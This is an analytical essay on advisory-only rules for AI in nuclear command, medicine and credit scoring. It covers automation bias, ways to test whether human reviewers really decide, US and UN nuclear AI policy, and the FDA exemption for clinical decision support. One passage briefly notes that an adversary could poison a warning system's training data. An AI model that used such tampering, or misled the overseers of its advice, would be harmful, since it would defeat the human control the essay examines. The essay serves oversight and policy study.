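# Keeping AI advisory: a safety rule in nuclear weapons, medicine, aviation and infrastructure, and how it erodes

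## What an advisory-only rule is and how to tell whether it holds

An advisory-only rule is a law, policy or norm that lets an AI system inform or recommend but reserves the decision for a person. Such rules govern parts of nuclear weapons policy, medicine, aviation and the running of power grids and nuclear plants. AI systems under these rules, called advisory systems, may rank, warn or suggest, but they cannot carry out the action. The rules are appealing because a person can stop a software mistake before it takes effect. It is hard to tell whether that person really decides, because the paperwork looks the same either way.

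A score can be advisory in form and still decide the outcome. A German bank refused a loan to a consumer, called OQ in court papers, after SCHUFA, a private credit agency, had sent it negative information about her. When OQ asked SCHUFA for the data behind that information, it told her the score and outlined its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets and said its partners made the actual decisions. Formally that was true, since a bank employee had refused the loan. But the German court that heard the dispute found that a low score led banks to refuse in almost all cases, and it referred the matter to the Court of Justice of the European Union. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), that court held that the score itself counts as an automated decision wherever the lender "draws strongly" on it. It reasoned that applicants could otherwise be left without an explanation,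 because the agency would not owe them one if it had decided nothing, and the bank generally does not have one to give.

Formal authority belongs to whoever may sign or refuse. The system's influence is how much the outcome depends on its output, and it would be visible if one could change the score and see what the bank did. The system has de facto control when its output determines the outcome because the person rarely can, or rarely does, decide otherwise, even if that person has formal authority.

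Police in Durham, England, worked under a similar division of labour from 2017. A program called HART sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending, and officers still chose between custody and rehabilitation. In practice they frequently followed the program, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. The EDPS considers a process automated in effect if people accept an output mainly because a machine produced it, and says an organisation whose staff rely heavily on recommendations should presume that this is happening. The officers' frequent agreement with HART is weak evidence about who decided, though, because they may have deferred to it or may have read the files and reached the same view.

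### What the rule restricts

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work that a machine can take over into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying the action out. In a hospital that checks head scans for bleeding, software could fetch the scan and the patient's history, calculate the probability of a bleed, recommend moving the patient up the queue, and reorder the queue. A single system can automate each function to a different degree, from fully manual to fully automatic.

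An advisory-only rule usually restricts acting, and sometimes choosing, but seldom restricts how a system selects and weighs information. A system can therefore comply in full while it selects everything the person will see, weighs it, and puts forward one option. *Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026), an essay on military command from the US National Defense University, argues that options curated by a machine narrow the choices a commander perceives before any human review begins. The essay points to early use in intelligence and surveillance work but gives no figures, so it describes a mechanism without showing how large the effect is.

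An advisory system can determine an outcome even without making a recommendation. If the hospital's software passes only suspicious scans to a radiologist, it determines what happens to all the others, at least for the time being, without anyone breaking the rule.

### Four ways for it to go wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to favour a machine's suggestion over other evidence or one's own judgment, as when a clerk sees "low risk" at the top of a file and stops reading. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a study of hiring software, quotes the standard definition from Mosier and colleagues, in which people use automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing".

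A commission error means acting on wrong advice. *Black Box Warning*, an article on language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study in which clinicians accepted a mistaken computer reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm, in a quarter of cases. An omission error means missing a problem because the system did not flag it. In the experiment reported in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, participants missed 28.7% more prescribing errors when the software failed to raise an alert than when they had no software.

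Under-use is the opposite failure, in which people ignore or override advice that would have improved the decision. Operators in some paper mills, for example, rejected automated controllers and lost their benefits. Parasuraman and Riley's *Humans and Automation* (1997) calls over-reliance "misuse" and under-use "disuse". Both matter for any safety rule, because a measure that reduces one can increase the other. Telling staff to distrust the machine will reduce commission errors, but it will also lead them to dismiss good warnings.

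Automation creep is slower. Tasks or authority pass from people to a system without anyone deciding to transfer them. One regular user of AI whom Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, interviewed had at first examined the system's work, then saw that it was doing well and concluded: "I can offload this. Let it do it." No policy changed that day. (The reasons people stop checking, some of them quite rational, have a literature of their own.)

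All of these terms describe what people do. In *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) stress that reliance is behavior and can diverge from trust, which is a state of mind. Someone who seriously doubts a system may still accept its output at the end of a long shift, so a survey of how much staff trust the software is weak evidence about who is deciding.

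### Measuring a warning system

Whether people should follow advice depends on how often it is right, which can be measured in several ways. Suppose a system screens 1,000 cases, of which 50 contain a real problem.

| | Problem present | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System raises a flag | 45 | 95 | 140 |
| System stays silent | 5 | 855 | 860 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real problems that the system flags, here 45 of 50, or 90%. Specificity is the share of problem-free cases that it does not flag, 855 of 950, also 90%. The false-alarm rate is the share of problem-free cases that it does flag, 95 of 950, or 10%.

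A false-alarm rate of 10% means that the system flags 10% of the cases without a problem, not that 10% of its alarms are false. Of the 140 flags here, 95 are false, which is 68%. That share rises as problems become rarer. If the same 50 problems were spread over 10,000 cases, the system would produce 45 true flags and 995 false ones, so about 96% of its alarms would be false. A person who dismisses such alarms unread will nearly always be right, but will sooner or later miss a real problem.

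One can measure sensitivity in the same way for the system alone, the person alone, and the person working with the system. Without the figure for the person alone, nobody can tell whether the advice helped.

### Three tests of whether a person still decides

Researchers have listed what a human overseer needs. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, name four conditions: the power to change the outcome, adequate knowledge of the situation, self-control (which very dull work can erode), and the intention to do the job properly. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, treat monitoring as signal detection, which amounts to applying the table above to the overseer, with the system's errors as the problems to catch. Signs of an error have to be available, the person has to notice them and interpret them correctly,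 and there has to be a workable way to intervene. These lists reduce to three tests that an outsider could apply.

The direct way to find out whether a person can detect wrong advice is to plant wrong recommendations among right ones and count how many the person catches. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026), a self-assessment form for EU institutions, includes planted anomalies, provided that they harm nobody, and periodic tests of staff working without the system. The unaided tests provide a baseline for judging the results. If a reviewer accepts 30% of wrong recommendations, the advice does harm only if the reviewer would have made fewer mistakes on the same cases alone.

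Asking people how carefully they check is not enough to tell whether an advisory-only rule holds. Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 participants programming tasks with an AI coding agent whose work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes defective in a way that the available checks did not reveal. Participants readily spotted the visible failures, but they often missed the hidden defects while remaining highly confident. They had run checks, but these were too generic to expose the defects. Although the agent wrote code rather than only giving advice, participants had the same task that an advisory-only rule gives people, which is to accept or reject finished work.

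The person also needs enough time and information to detect an error. Sterz and colleagues give the example of an overseer with only a few seconds to react to a warning. More time would not have helped the bank employee in the SCHUFA case find an error in the score, because the factors and weights were a trade secret. Workload also matters, and the EDPS checklist includes a maximum quota of cases per shift. A reviewer who catches every planted error in a quiet training room may catch few of them at the pace of a normal working day, so a detection test needs to use the real workload.

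One test of an advisory-only rule is whether the person can refuse the advice without penalty. Some powers of refusal are what Sterz and colleagues call "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that does not work or a right to object when the organisation routinely disregards objections. The EDPS recounts that when England's exam regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise school grades in 2020, its external advisory group had no power to change how the algorithm was applied. Even when people can refuse, they may have reasons not to. Sterz and colleagues suggest that people have a reason to agree if they must file a report after every override but not after agreeing. The EDPS suggests that people may also agree because they fear blame if the advice they reject later proves correct. Both effects are plausible, but neither work measures how strong they are. Agreement can also be penalised,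 which pushes people towards under-using the advice.

An advisory-only rule has to pass all three tests to hold. A reviewer who sees an error but has no power to act on it is responsible for preventing harm without any means of doing so, which Gaube and colleagues describe as an illusion of human control.

### Why a 95% agreement rate proves nothing by itself

Organisations rarely run these tests. They tend to have a log instead, and the easiest number to calculate from it is the agreement rate, the share of cases in which the person's decision matches the system's advice. Critics cite a high rate as proof of rubber-stamping, and defenders cite it as proof that the system is good.

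Suppose an AI system makes 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewer A accepts the 950 right ones and rejects the 50 wrong ones. Reviewer B accepts all 50 wrong ones and, out of misplaced caution, rejects 50 of the right ones. Both reviewers agree with the system 95% of the time, but Reviewer A makes no mistakes, while Reviewer B makes 100, twice as many as the system would have made with nobody reviewing it.

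In general, let *w* be the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* the share of wrong ones that the reviewer rejects, and *r* the share of right ones that the reviewer rejects. Then:

agreement rate = 1 − *wc* − (1 − *w*)*r*

An auditor who knows only the agreement rate has one equation with three unknowns. If *w* is 5%, an agreement rate of 95% is compatible with any value of *c* from zero to 100%. The override rate, another popular indicator, is one minus the agreement rate, so it has the same limitation. The EDPS checklist sensibly lists the error-detection rate alongside the override rate.

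Agreement rates become informative once the system's error rate is known. If reviewers agree 99% of the time with a system that is wrong 5% of the time, they reject only 10 recommendations in every 1,000, while 50 are wrong. Even if every rejection were correct, they would catch only one error in five. When the agreement rate is higher than the system's accuracy, reviewers are accepting some of its mistakes.

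The "almost all cases" in the SCHUFA judgment is also an agreement rate, since it describes how often the bank refused a loan when the score was low. The CJEU had to decide whether the score significantly affected the applicant, and evidence of its influence was enough for that. Judging whether a safety rule holds also requires knowing how many of the refusals were mistaken and whether anyone at the bank would have noticed, which no one in the case had to establish.

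### The rule as containment

Most ways of making AI safer try to improve the system itself, through better data, more testing or different training. An advisory-only rule instead cuts the direct connection between the system's output and action. A bug, a faulty sensor or an intruder's tampering cannot make software open a valve it does not control, even if the engineers foresaw none of them. The rule is therefore a form of containment, which limits what a system can do directly, however good or bad the system is. This is also why people are interested in confining a far more capable AI to answering questions.

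The bound covers only the system's direct effects. The system can still affect outcomes by persuading or misleading the person who acts on its advice, and how much it does so depends on the three tests. Reviewers A and B had the same rule and the same system, but A stopped all 50 wrong recommendations while B let all of them take effect.

The EDPS checklist advises that a system which needs frequent human correction to avoid harm has a design fault and should stay out of service until someone has mitigated the risk. This is sound advice for credit scores or welfare claims, because organisations can test the system against thousands of past cases. It is less helpful for events that have hardly ever happened, because nobody can measure the system's error rate and no reviewer has had much practice at recognising a wrong answer.

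## Written rules: keeping AI advisory in nuclear weapons decisions

Nuclear attack is the extreme case of an event too rare to test a warning system against. Governments' written rules for AI in this field mostly concern the launch order, which comes at the end of a long process.

*Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (Shanahan, 2025) describes that process for the United States. Shanahan, a lieutenant general and the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, lists five functions: managing nuclear forces, planning their use, monitoring the situation, deciding, and directing the forces to carry out the decision. Leaders perform these functions through nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the equipment, procedures and people that bring them warnings and transmit their orders. The US Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems.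 Software that interprets radar data is part of monitoring, and software that drafts strike options is part of planning. Both can shape what a president believes when deciding, even if they have no power to launch anything.

### What governments promised between 2022 and 2026

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France submitted a working paper to the review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the main treaty limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. They promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. Shanahan points out that the paper does not mention AI.

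The word "informing" makes this promise unusually broad, since it covers steps before the decision. But the promise requires only that people control and take part in those steps. An officer who briefs the president from a threat assessment written by an AI system is involved in informing the decision. The three governments also left "critical" undefined, so any of them could argue that a program for sorting satellite images falls outside the promise. The US State Department put the same wording into its 2023 draft of a political declaration on military AI, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons.

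Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower statement in Lima on 16 November 2024. They affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to official accounts of the meeting quoted in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026). Kimball directs the Arms Control Association, a US group that campaigns for limits on nuclear weapons. The statement is not binding and covers only the decision to use the weapons. The two leaders also called for prudence in developing military AI, which does not prohibit any specific practice.

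In *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act, the U.S. Congress made it US policy that AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" in carrying out the president's decisions on nuclear use. Congress did not define the phrase. On an ordinary reading, a person has to do something to make a launch happen, which would exclude a system that launches unless somebody cancels. The requirement covers the steps after the president has decided, but not what the president saw beforehand. Congress also welcomed AI as a way to make early-warning networks more secure and planning more efficient, while asking for "particular care". The section contains no reporting duty or penalty.

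The UN General Assembly went further in resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). It demanded human control and oversight of NC3 systems as a whole, including those that use AI, so the demand covers warning and planning as well as launch. It also urged the nuclear-weapon states to publish policies confirming that such systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions on the use of nuclear weapons". In the preamble, the Assembly expressed concern about "induced distortions in decision-making environments", which is close to the problem of bad advice. It also mentioned automation bias, but oddly as something that affects training data and algorithms rather than the people who read the output. The resolution does not define control or oversight, and it is not binding.

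The vote on 1 December 2025 was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists the nine opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia, Britain and the United States. China, India and Pakistan abstained, so no nuclear-armed state voted in favour. *Global Governance of the AI–Nuclear Nexus* (Mennesson and Harjani, 2026) collects the reasons several of them gave. Russia thought the nuclear-weapon states should discuss the matter among themselves before the Assembly took it up. France, Britain and the United States objected that the text ignored AI's potential benefits for NC3, and China's reasoning was similar. Pakistan complained that the resolution left out risks beyond NC3 and differences in how states run these systems and what they disclose.

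None of these reasons is an objection to human control over launch. France and Britain voted against a text whose preamble quotes their own policy of maintaining that control. Mennesson and Harjani infer that the nuclear powers wanted to avoid creating even non-binding expectations about their conduct. The US position on a companion resolution about military AI in general supports that inference. *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that the US delegation warned there of a "global governance regime" with centralised control over the technology.

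At their September 2026 summit in Washington, Presidents Donald Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, CBS News reported in *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. After they met again in Shenzhen in November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". "SI", for "super intelligence", is the Trump administration's term for AI. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent added that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, but did not mention nuclear weapons.

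The understanding implicitly covers a nuclear launch, along with many other major military operations. Its wording, at least as Bessent gave it, is weaker than the 2024 wording. A person can be involved in a decision without controlling it, and Bessent's phrase describes the AI as making the decision.

These texts best protect a person's power to refuse. A president who receives a mistaken warning remains free not to act on it. The other two tests of an advisory-only rule require that the president, or someone on the staff, be able to recognise the mistake and have the time and information to do so. The texts set no standard for either. They also do not require anyone to tell the president that an AI system produced the warning. Shanahan thinks it fairly likely that leaders will not know, because AI in conventional intelligence and surveillance systems feeds into nuclear assessments.

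The vocabulary is also unsettled. A system with a "human in the loop" normally waits for a person to act, while a human "on the loop" supervises and may step in. SIPRI's *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the AI Nuclear Nexus* (2025), from a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, finds little clarity about what states mean by either term, or by "human control". Two governments could therefore make the same promise and run quite different systems.

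### What NSPM-11 revoked

For about 19 months, US agencies had a more specific rule. The White House's *National Security Memorandum on AI: Governance and Risk Management Framework* (October 2024) prohibited them from using AI for several purposes, including removing a human "in the loop" for actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons.

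The framework also barred agencies from circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output unless they warned readers of this. It required them to take steps against over-reliance on AI, such as automation bias, in "high-impact" uses, where AI output is a principal basis for a decision that could seriously endanger national security.

President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June 2026. Section 3(f) "rescinds and replaces National Security Memorandum-25 and associated guidance". NSM-25 was Biden's order on AI in national security. The new memorandum does not name the framework, so whether the nuclear bar survived depends on whether the framework counts as associated guidance.

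The framework almost certainly fell with Biden's memorandum, and so did its bar on removing people from nuclear-use decisions. Its opening paragraph describes it as building on and fulfilling section 4.2 of the memorandum, and the two came out together, as the privacy group EPIC notes in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI*. Nothing in the public text of NSPM-11 replaces the bar, and the word "nuclear" does not appear there. NSPM-11 requires AI systems to be "controllable", but defines this as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action, which a person watching an automatic process could satisfy. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right* describes the approach as placing accountability in the military chain of command rather than with outside regulators.

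Section 1638 remains in force because a president cannot repeal a statute by memorandum. But it protects only the execution of a decision, not the advice that leads to it. The framework, which the United States did not keep, also covered the actions that inform a decision.

The policy may well continue in practice. In its report to the 2026 NPT review conference, which Kimball quotes, the US government committed to keeping a human in the loop "in all cases" for both informing and executing the president's decisions. But that is a declaration to other governments, and it does not bind agencies as the framework did. NSPM-11 also ordered a new governance policy and a classified annex within 90 days, by early September 2026. Either document could restore the ban, though outsiders could not check the annex.

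Congress has considered a firmer rule. In 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the committee left out a ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand had proposed in a separate bill. The committee's bill also requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" in planning military attacks, but NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* notes that it does not define what that judgment would involve.

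### Arguments about AI in warning and planning

US commanders want AI mainly to help them handle data. General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" but keep the AI subordinate to people. A year later his successor, Richard Correll, called AI and machine learning "integral" to the command's mission and credited them with making sense of vast streams of data. Neither statement shows how close these tools come to a nuclear decision. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any state intending to put AI directly into NC3.

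The best argument for AI in early warning is that it could give leaders more time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* suggests that software could process large volumes of satellite, radar and other signals faster than present methods. Suppose analysts need eight minutes to assess a possible attack, leaving the president seven. If software cuts the assessment to two minutes, the president has thirteen. Shanahan adds that AI could make detection more consistent and help inspectors verify arms agreements. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) argues that AI could strengthen human control over nuclear weapons in some settings, since nuclear states care a great deal about controlling access to them.

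Keeping AI out of nuclear warning systems would also leave their existing errors in place. Automated systems produced false alarms long before modern AI, including the one that the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov disbelieved in 1983, and better software might have produced fewer.

Critics doubt that leaders would get to keep the time saved. In the example above, commanders might come to expect an answer six minutes sooner instead of leaving the president the extra time, particularly if they believe the adversary has sped up too. The General Assembly's preamble warns of "shortened action and response windows" for this reason, and Shanahan judges that the dangers of much faster decisions probably outweigh the benefits. Whether the same software gives leaders more time or leads to faster decisions depends on military doctrine, above all on whether a country plans to launch before incoming missiles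 land.

Such a system may also be inaccurate. Mennesson and Harjani point out that there is little data to train or test it on, so a system that does well in simulations may still fail in a real crisis. An adversary could tamper with the training data so that the system ignores certain threats, and the tampering might go unnoticed until a crisis.

Even a very accurate system would be hard to supervise. Suppose it examines one ambiguous event a day and mistakes one harmless event in 10,000 for an attack. It would raise a false alarm about once every 27 years. If no attack came in that time, every alarm would be false, but the staff would have watched the system judge roughly 10,000 events in a row correctly, so they would have good reason to trust it and almost no experience of it failing.

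Shanahan worries more about errors that never appear as an alarm. A small mistake in one model can pass into the next, and by the time it reaches a leader it may look like a settled fact about the enemy. In a speech a year after the article, *Lt. Gen Jack Shanahan Remarks on Mitigating the Risks of AI Integration*, Shanahan (2026) suggested that the most consequential risks may come from AI "shaping what commanders believe to be true" rather than from giving it authority over the weapons. His judgment is informed by running military AI programmes, but there is no public record of NC3 performance to check it against, and experiments with simulated nuclear scenarios can test only parts of it.

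Advice from AI can be dangerous because it is accurate. If AI could reliably find submarines and mobile missile launchers, the countries that own them would lose confidence that their forces could survive a first strike, and in a crisis they might be tempted to fire first. An advisory-only rule doesn't prevent this, because the danger comes from what those countries believe the software can do.

Some nuclear uses of AI are riskier than others. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* describes the safer uses as those with low stakes, time for human review, clear ways to judge the output, and a means of containing and repairing failures. Scheduling maintenance fits this description well. Drafting war plans in peacetime has much higher stakes but allows months of review. Attack warning with minutes to respond has the highest stakes, the least time, and hardly any real cases to test against.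 Extra time would also help most there, which is why the two camps disagree most sharply about it.

### Proposals to go further

Kimball considers a human in the loop necessary but insufficient, and proposes that nuclear-armed states build "firebreaks" into their command systems. A firebreak automatically blocks any action leading to nuclear use or escalation unless a person approves it. Command systems would then enforce what had been only a promise, which is a real improvement, particularly against software faults. But firebreaks protect the same step as the existing texts, human approval, so they would not stop an action approved by someone whom the software had misled.

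Kimball's proposed ban on AI target selection would apply to advice. It would cover war plans prepared in advance and "adaptive targeting", in which planners choose new targets during a conflict. Kimball worries that leaders with minutes to act may receive a list of responses devised by an algorithm. They would be free to reject them all, but might have no time to think of others.

Governments can also find out where AI already influences nuclear decisions. They can do this by including the effects of AI in fail-safe reviews, which are internal examinations of how error or unauthorised action might lead to nuclear use. Shanahan proposes studies that would do much of this by tracing AI's influence through NC3 and the conventional systems around it, ranking the possible failures from most likely to most dangerous, and using adversarial testing to look for more. Shanahan also wants explicit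 disclosure whenever generative AI contributes to an assessment that supports nuclear options. The revoked US framework required similar disclosure for intelligence analysis based solely on AI. Leaders who know that software wrote an assessment may still be unable to judge it, but they can ask for a second one.

An article in War on the Rocks, a defence policy publication, proposes a numerical ceiling on the probability of an accidental launch. This would force governments to compare AI with the system it replaces instead of relying on whether a person is present. However, it would be hard to show that a system meets the ceiling. After *n* years without an accident, statisticians can say with 95% confidence only that the yearly risk is below about 3/*n*, so demonstrating a risk below one in 10,000 per year from experience alone would take about 30,000 years. Engineers would have to estimate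 the risk from the failure rates of components and people instead. The chance that a tired officer believes a false warning is among the hardest of these to estimate.

Kimball also proposes that nuclear-armed states report regularly to a standing group of government experts on how they use AI in nuclear command. *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (Kimball, 2026) adds independent audits. International checks are difficult because satellites can count missile silos but cannot show what software an analyst is using. For that reason, *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* considers agreements to limit AI in this field unlikely, even with highly intrusive inspections. National auditors with security clearance would have a better chance. They could plant false warnings in exercises, although Shanahan cautions that no simulation captures all of NC3 in a real crisis.

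Kimball's remaining proposal, which is older than the debate about AI, is for nuclear-armed states to move away from postures that call for prompt retaliation. A leader who did not have to respond before the missiles landed could wait to see whether the warning was true.

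## Written rules: the US exemption for medical software a clinician can check

Congress exempted medical software from regulation if a clinician can review the reasons for its recommendations and it meets three other criteria. The maker can sell such software without first submitting it to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. The nuclear texts do not require that anyone be able to check an AI system's advice.

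The legal definition of a medical device covers any software intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, according to *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* by Hardian Health, a consultancy that advises device makers. Read literally, that includes a pop-up about drug interactions as well as a program that reads brain scans. The 21st Century Cures Act of December 2016 removed five categories of software from the definition, including clinical decision support, software that helps health professionals decide about prevention, diagnosis or treatment.

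The maker of exempt software does not need the FDA clearance or approval that a device maker may need before selling a product, so nobody at the agency examines whether the software's recommendations are good. In effect, Congress replaced the regulator's check with a check by the clinician for each patient. The exemption does not cover software that meets the legal criteria for the highest-risk class of device, or software used in making and transfusing blood. After giving notice and taking comments, the health secretary can also bring other software back under regulation if it is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

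### The four criteria

Software has to meet all four criteria to be exempt. FDA explains how it interprets them in non-binding guidance, most recently *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

1. **Inputs.** The software must not acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test instrument, or a pattern or signal from a sensor system. A program may use a radiologist's written report but not the scan itself, so software that reads mammograms is outside the exemption. A single blood glucose result is acceptable. A continuous monitor's readings are a pattern, and FDA concedes that there is a continuum between the two.
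2. **Information.** The software must display, analyse or print medical information, either about the patient or from sources such as guidelines and published studies. FDA expects "well-understood and accepted sources" to support the information's relevance to the patient's care.
3. **Recommendations.** The software must support or advise a health professional. Software that advises patients directly fails. FDA also fails software that replaces the professional's judgment or gives a specific output or directive, such as one diagnosis.
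4. **Independent review.** The maker must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for the recommendations, so that the professional does not "rely primarily" on them.

The input and information criteria limit the data the software can use, and the recommendation criterion limits the form of its advice. Only the independent-review criterion concerns whether the clinician is in a position to disagree with that advice.

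### What independent review requires

The criterion does not define "basis", but FDA's recommendations give it a fairly full meaning. FDA recommends telling clinicians what information the software needs, how its makers developed it, what data they used, and how it performed in validation studies. Clinicians should also be able to see how the logic applied to the individual patient and whether any expected data were missing. The bank employee in the SCHUFA case had almost none of this information.

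Two of FDA's hypothetical examples show how much depends on disclosure. Both programs search a database of clinical studies and rank approved treatments for a patient, one for cancer and the other for depression. FDA does not assume that either program ranks treatments more accurately. The cancer program qualifies for the exemption because the doctor can open the full study reports and see which studies best match the patient. The depression program is a device because it does not provide the full reports or identify the closest matches.

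To "independently review" that material, a clinician needs time and training. FDA does not exempt software for critical, time-sensitive decisions because it considers the user unlikely to have time for the review. In its examples of exempt software, the maker expects clinicians to have enough time, but FDA does not ask the maker to find out whether they do.

The phrase "not rely primarily" does not limit how often clinicians may agree with the software. FDA reads it to mean that clinicians should rely on their own judgment, and a high agreement rate does not show whether they do.

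The criterion also depends on what the maker intends rather than how clinicians use the software. FDA can examine the software's design and labelling and, in doubtful cases, ask for usability tests. But the software does not become a device just because the doctors at one hospital accept every suggestion without reading it.

The criterion mainly addresses two of the three tests of an advisory-only rule, time and information, and assumes that clinicians who have both will detect mistakes. It leaves employers to decide how much power clinicians have to refuse a recommendation, so a hospital could demand a written justification for every override without affecting the software's exemption.

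### How the guidance changed between 2022 and 2026

FDA took a stricter line in its September 2022 guidance, which the consultancy Innolitics transcribed under the misdated title *2017 FDA Guidance* (2022). FDA replaced that guidance on 6 January 2026 without inviting public comment. Its commissioner, Marty Makary, said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation".

The largest change concerns software that offers a single recommendation. In 2022 FDA held that such software failed the recommendation criterion because of automation bias, reasoning that users are more likely to accept a single answer without considering other information. It treated a risk score for a specific disease the same way. Under the new guidance a single recommendation still fails the criterion, but FDA will not enforce the device rules if only one option is "clinically appropriate" and the software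 meets the other criteria. The guidance's examples include software that recommends a particular antibiotic and software that predicts a patient's risk of heart trouble.

This policy, known as enforcement discretion, is weaker than an exemption. Gonzalez and Newberger (2026) point out in *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* that FDA can withdraw it. Otherwise, the result for makers is the same.

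There was a good case for relaxing the old rule. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary, reports that makers had to list several options even when only one made clinical sense. Adding treatments that no doctor would choose is unlikely to make anyone think harder. But Covington notes that FDA did not explain how a maker should show that only one option is appropriate. If the software wrongly rules out an alternative, the doctor sees one recommendation and no sign that there was another option. FDA removed its warning about single answers without giving evidence that it was wrong.

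FDA also moved its discussion of automation bias from the recommendation criterion to the independent-review criterion. Urgency, which counted against software under both criteria in 2022, now counts only under independent review. Since software that fails any one criterion is a device, Gonzalez and Newberger think the move changes nothing in practice. But it does keep the new leniency from covering emergencies. FDA overlooks only a failure of the recommendation criterion, so a program that gives a single answer in an urgent situation still fails independent review and remains a device.

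The cutoff for urgency is unclear. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), from another law firm, Cooley, gives a response within 24 hours as an example of an immediate response. At an industry briefing in March, transcribed in FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026), an official confirmed that software predicting heart trouble in the next 24 hours fails the exemption's urgency test, but added that software predicting some other harms within 24 hours might pass.

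Cooley objects that doctors make urgent decisions throughout their careers, and that FDA still supports its concern about automation bias with one aerospace paper from 2004. The complaint about the citation is fair, but it does not show that the concern is wrong. FDA could have cited medical evidence, such as the experiment on electronic prescribing.

FDA has also loosened its wording on transparency. In 2022 it recommended a summary of the software's "logic or methods". It now recommends a summary of the "general approach", at a level of detail suited to the user, which could include the logic or methods. It also advises makers to avoid information overload and put the most useful facts first. Gonzalez and Newberger welcome this for companies with complex or proprietary algorithms, because the earlier recommendations seemed almost impossible to meet. Clinicians may well read a short summary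 more often, but a doctor who learns only that the makers applied machine learning to hospital records has little basis for judging a particular recommendation that looks odd.

FDA reissued the guidance on 29 January without changing the policy. The only change it lists is a minor correction, which deleted leftover references to time-critical decisions from the pages on the recommendation criterion.

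### Applying the criteria to three programs

FDA's examples of exempt software include the kind of program a kidney specialist might use to match patients with end-stage kidney disease to a treatment guideline. The program takes the diagnosis, laboratory results and demographic details from the patient's record and lists the treatments the guideline supports.

A hospital ward also has an alarm for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It analyses a stream of heart-rate and oxygen readings and alerts a nurse to signs that a patient is deteriorating.

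In a clinic, a doctor types a patient's history into a language model, which names one diagnosis and gives a well-written explanation.

| Criterion | Guideline matcher | Real-time sepsis alarm | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Passes: it uses single results and written records | Fails: a stream of readings is a pattern | Passes if the doctor enters only text and single results |
| Information | Passes: patient records and a recognised guideline | Fails: FDA does not count such patterns as medical information | Depends on whether accepted sources support the answer |
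| Recommendations | Passes: it lists options for a professional | Fails: it gives a specific output | Fails, though FDA may not enforce the rules if only one diagnosis is appropriate |
| Independent review | Passes: the doctor can compare the patient with the guideline | Fails: there is too little time | Depends on what the doctor can check |

The guideline matcher passes the last test because the doctor can check its suggestions against a source outside the software. If it suggests a treatment the patient does not qualify for, the doctor can find the relevant line in the guideline, compare it with the laboratory result and see the mistake.

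The sepsis alarm would remain a device even if it used only single results from the patient's record. It would then satisfy the input and information criteria, but it would still give a specific output for an urgent decision. Failing the exemption does not prohibit the alarm. Its maker has to meet FDA's requirements for devices, which makes sense for advice that nobody has time to review. (How hospital staff respond to sepsis alerts once they are in use is a separate matter, with its own field record.)

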